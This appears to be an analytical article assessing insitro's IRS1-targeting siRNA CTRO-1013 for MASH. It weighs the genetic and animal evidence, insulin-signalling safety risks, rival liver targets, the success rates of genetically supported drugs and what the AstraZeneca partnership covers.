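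This step matters because a genetic study can't show whether a drug should raise or lower a protein in a particular organ. The cell results suggest a drug should lower IRS1 in the liver. The human genetic evidence is harder to interpret, because insitro reports that people with more damaging variants of IRS1 had more liver fat and higher levels of liver enzymes, a sign of liver injury. Taken alone, that would suggest a drug should raise IRS1, the opposite of what CTRO-1013 does.

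insitro does not explain the apparent conflict, but there is a plausible explanation. People inherit a variant in every tissue, and IRS1 also helps fat and muscle respond to insulin. If it works poorly there, fat tissue releases more fatty acids and muscle takes up less sugar, so more of both reaches the liver. The pancreas also releases more insulin, which makes the liver produce more fat. A drug that lowers IRS1 only in the liver could reduce fat production without causing the problems in other tissues. In a 2011 study in *Nature Genetics*, Kilpeläinen and colleagues linked a common variant near IRS1 to lower activity of the gene, less body fat and a less healthy metabolism, which fits this account.

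If that is right, the human data show that IRS1 affects metabolism, but the evidence for lowering it in the liver comes from cells and animals. insitro describes CTRO-1013 as having a genetically validated target. That fairly describes how the company found the gene, but it makes the evidence for the drug sound stronger than it is.

insitro also reports a link between IRS1 and liver scarring that remains after adjusting for liver fat. This would be valuable if it holds up. However, adjusting for a poor estimate of liver fat removes only part of fat's influence. If insitro used an estimate that explains 37% of the variation, much of the effect of fat would remain and could look like a separate effect on scarring.

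### What the animal tests found

insitro has tested IRS1 silencing in mice and monkeys. It presented the results below at a diabetes conference in June 2026.

| Animals | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obese mice | One dose, measured after a month | IRS1 in the liver down 85%, production of new fat down 59%, liver triglycerides down 45% |
| Mice on a diet that causes MASH and scarring | One dose every four weeks for 16 weeks | TIMP-1 down 37%, CK-18 down 68% |
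| Cynomolgus monkeys | Followed for 90 days | IRS1 stayed low, with no effect on control of blood sugar |

In late 2025 the company had reported a 60% fall in liver triglycerides with CTRO-1013 in animals.

The results for fat are good. The drug reached the liver, lowered its target and slowed the intended process. The mice's overall disease activity score also improved.

The evidence on scarring is much weaker. TIMP-1 is a protein that blocks the enzymes that break down collagen, and people with more scarring tend to have more of it in their blood. CK-18 comes from inside liver cells and enters the blood when they die. Lower levels suggest less injury and perhaps slower scarring, but they don't show that the liver had less scar tissue. insitro announced that silencing IRS1 had "reduced fibrosis progression", but the scarring result it gave from the 16-week test was based on TIMP-1 in the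 blood. It was still analyzing the liver tissue in June.

The failures of two earlier MASH drugs are good reasons for caution about CTRO-1013. Selonsertib cut a marker of collagen in mice by about as much as CTRO-1013's approach cut TIMP-1, but it failed in patients. AZD2693 also failed in patients, although silencing its target, PNPLA3, had worked in mice. CTRO-1013 has less evidence behind it today than AZD2693 had when AstraZeneca started the FORTUNA trial.

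Some evidence from patients suggests that reducing the liver's fat production can help. In a phase 2 trial published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2024, Loomba and colleagues tested denifanstat, a pill that blocks an enzyme liver cells need to make fat. After a year, disease activity had improved in 38% of patients on the drug and 16% of those on placebo. IRS1 acts earlier in the same process, so CTRO-1013 might have a similar effect.

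Kim and colleagues reported in *Cell Metabolism* in 2017 that another drug, Merck's MK-4074, which blocks a different fat-making enzyme, cut liver fat in people by 36% but roughly tripled the triglycerides in their blood. Silencing IRS1 may not have that effect because it works differently, but insitro will need to watch blood fats closely.

### The risk of blocking an insulin signal

When insulin binds to a liver cell, IRS1 helps pass the signal to enzymes inside. The signal's two main effects are that the liver releases less glucose into the blood and makes more fat. In people with insulin resistance, insulin holds back glucose release less, so blood sugar rises, but it often continues to drive fat production. insitro wants to reduce that fat production, but its drug could weaken insulin's control of glucose release even more.

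Liver cells also have a related protein, IRS2, which could keep blood sugar under control when IRS1 is low. Kubota and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2016 that obese mice have more IRS1 in the part of the liver that makes most of the fat, which supports insitro's choice. But in mice bred without liver IRS1, the liver made less fat in response to insulin and also failed to hold back glucose.

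insitro's result in monkeys is therefore its most useful safety finding. Monkeys are closer to people than mice are, and their blood sugar control did not change over 90 days. But insitro did not describe them as having diabetes, and healthy animals may be able to compensate for a change that sick patients can't. Many people with MASH have type 2 diabetes, and they would take the drug for years. An siRNA's effect also lasts for months, so a patient whose blood sugar rose could not simply stop the drug and recover within days.

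A first human trial could address part of this question fairly quickly by tracking blood sugar and measuring liver fat with MRI. Showing whether the drug heals scars would take a much longer trial.

### When human trials might begin

CTRO-1013 does not appear to have entered human trials yet. In June 2026, insitro expected to start trials by the end of the year. In September, insitro (2026) said its programmes against liver fat and scarring would enter the clinic in early 2027. A delay of a few months is common at this stage, when companies are finishing the safety tests that regulators require.

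The company has also hired a chief medical officer, Hideo Makimura, who has worked on treatments for both diseases. At Johnson & Johnson, Makimura led the phase 1 work on an siRNA against PNPLA3 for MASH. Makimura most recently worked at Affinia Therapeutics on AFTX-201, the gene therapy for dilated cardiomyopathy caused by BAG3 variants. insitro appointed Makimura five weeks before the AstraZeneca deal, though it did not connect the two.

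A rival siRNA has already reduced liver fat sharply in people. The Biotech Times' *Regeneron CIDEB siRNA cuts liver fat 80% in MASLD trial* (2026) describes a drug that silences CIDEB, a gene that helps fat droplets in liver cells grow. Thirty-six weeks after a single dose, liver fat had returned to normal in 62% of patients. The best reduction insitro has reported is 60%, in animals, so CTRO-1013 would have to do well in its first trial to look competitive on fat alone. A clear effect on scarring would distinguish it more.

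### How IRS1 compares with other genetic targets

The genetic evidence for CIDEB is much easier to interpret than the evidence for IRS1. In a 2022 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Verweij and colleagues found that the odds of liver disease were about a third lower in people with rare variants that damage CIDEB. A drug that silences CIDEB imitates those variants. The evidence for HSD17B13, which AstraZeneca tried to silence with AZD7503, is similar.

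| Gene | What human genetics shows | Case for lowering the protein | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEB | People with damaged copies have less liver disease | Direct human evidence | Liver fat down 80% in people |
| HSD17B13 | People with a disabled version have less liver disease | Direct human evidence | GSK drug has completed phase 2b; AstraZeneca dropped its own |
| PNPLA3 | People with an altered version have more liver disease | Mostly from cells and mice | AZD2693 failed in phase 2; rivals continue |
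| IRS1 | People with more damaging variants have more liver fat | From cells and animals, and apparently in conflict with the human data | Tested in mice and monkeys |

IRS1 may still be a better drug target than PNPLA3. PNPLA3 drugs may help only patients with two copies of the harmful variant, but an IRS1 drug would not depend on a particular genotype, because all livers use IRS1 and many people with MASH make too much new fat. An IRS1 drug would also reduce the supply of fat within the liver, whereas a PNPLA3 drug mainly helps the liver get rid of fat.

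insitro, like the researchers who found PNPLA3, began with the genetics of liver fat in a general population, so IRS1 too may matter little once a patient has advanced scarring.

### How much genetic evidence improves a drug's chances

insitro says that targets with human genetic support have historically been two to four times as likely to lead to an approved drug. Independent research broadly supports this. In *Nature Genetics* in 2015, Nelson and colleagues estimated that choosing targets with genetic support could double the success rate of drugs in development. Minikel and colleagues repeated the analysis with much more data in *Nature* in 2024. They found that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as drugs without it.

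The advantage was about 3.7-fold for genes that cause rare inherited diseases and about twofold for genes found through genome-wide association studies. insitro's liver work mainly involves genes in the second group, while many cardiomyopathy genes are in the first. However, REALM-DCM shows that knowing that a gene causes a disease doesn't guarantee a good drug.

AstraZeneca reached a similar conclusion from its own record, so it had reason to favour genetics long before it hired insitro. Cook and colleagues reviewed the company's projects in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2014 and reported that 73% of phase 2 projects with some genetic link between target and disease were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43% of those without one.

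Most drugs with genetic support still fail. If 8% of drugs without it get from phase 1 to approval, about 21% of drugs with it would, at 2.6 times the rate. AZD2693's failure is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that genetics is a poor guide. The advantage is still worth a lot of money, because a company would need to start trials of about five drugs to get one approval instead of about twelve.

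These studies look back at drugs that companies had already chosen to test, and those with genetic support may have been better in other ways too. The studies mostly tested whether a gene was linked to a disease, not whether the drug changed the protein in the direction the genetics suggested, so the average is a poor guide to IRS1. The gene also has to be linked to the right condition, and one linked to liver fat is not necessarily linked to scarring.

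Minikel and colleagues found that the advantage hardly depended on the size of a variant's effect, and depended more on confidence that researchers had identified the right gene. This slightly favours IRS1, because insitro found damaging variants that point to IRS1 itself rather than a neighbouring gene. It also means that PNPLA3's unusually large effect on liver disease was less reassuring for AstraZeneca than it might seem.

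### insitro's work on the heart

insitro does not appear to have published a target or a drug candidate for heart muscle disease. In September 2026 it said it had nine programmes, and the ones it described were for liver disease, ALS and brown fat, a type of fat tissue that burns energy to make heat. The heart half of the AstraZeneca deal therefore depends on whether its methods will work in a new organ.

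The brown fat research is the best evidence that insitro's approach to MASH might also work in heart muscle disease. Brown fat is hard to measure in large groups, so insitro used software to estimate it from scans, looked for genes linked to it and then tested some of them in the laboratory. insitro's *Mapping the Genetics of Brown Fat* describes this as the same approach the company used in MASH. The heart should be easier to measure than brown fat, and the harder part would be choosing a gene and proving that it matters in heart muscle.

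This fits Daphne Koller's comment that the heart research might take longer than the work on MASH. In the same interview, quoted by 金融界, she said most AI drug companies work on the steps after choosing a target, whereas insitro concentrates on where to intervene in a disease.

insitro's partnership with Bristol Myers Squibb gives a rough idea of how long "longer" might be. According to insitro (2025), the companies signed a five-year agreement in 2020. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Insitro Inc.'* shows that Bristol Myers Squibb selected its first ALS target in December 2024, about four years later. If the heart work takes as long, AstraZeneca might have its first heart target around 2030. insitro has better tools now and the heart is easier to scan than the nerve cells affected by ALS, so it could be faster.

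### Is CTRO-1013 part of the AstraZeneca deal?

Neither company appears to have said whether the deal includes CTRO-1013, but the public terms suggest it does not. Under the terms Wingrove reports, insitro's work on each target ends at the development-candidate stage, which CTRO-1013 has already passed. insitro still described the drug as its own programme in 2026, and kept worldwide rights to the liver drugs covered by the Lilly agreements.

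If the deal excludes CTRO-1013, the result of insitro's best-known liver work, AstraZeneca is paying for a share of what remains, including hundreds of other genetic signals, the cell models and the people who know how to use them. insitro has probably kept its two favourite liver targets for its own siRNAs. Its next targets may be weaker, though pharmaphorum reports that the partners are looking for novel targets, and AstraZeneca's data could change the ranking.

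The two companies could also become competitors. If CTRO-1013 works, it could reach patients years before any drug from the partnership, and AstraZeneca would then have to show that its own drug adds something. In heart muscle disease, insitro has announced no programme of its own, so AstraZeneca may get first choice of what insitro finds.
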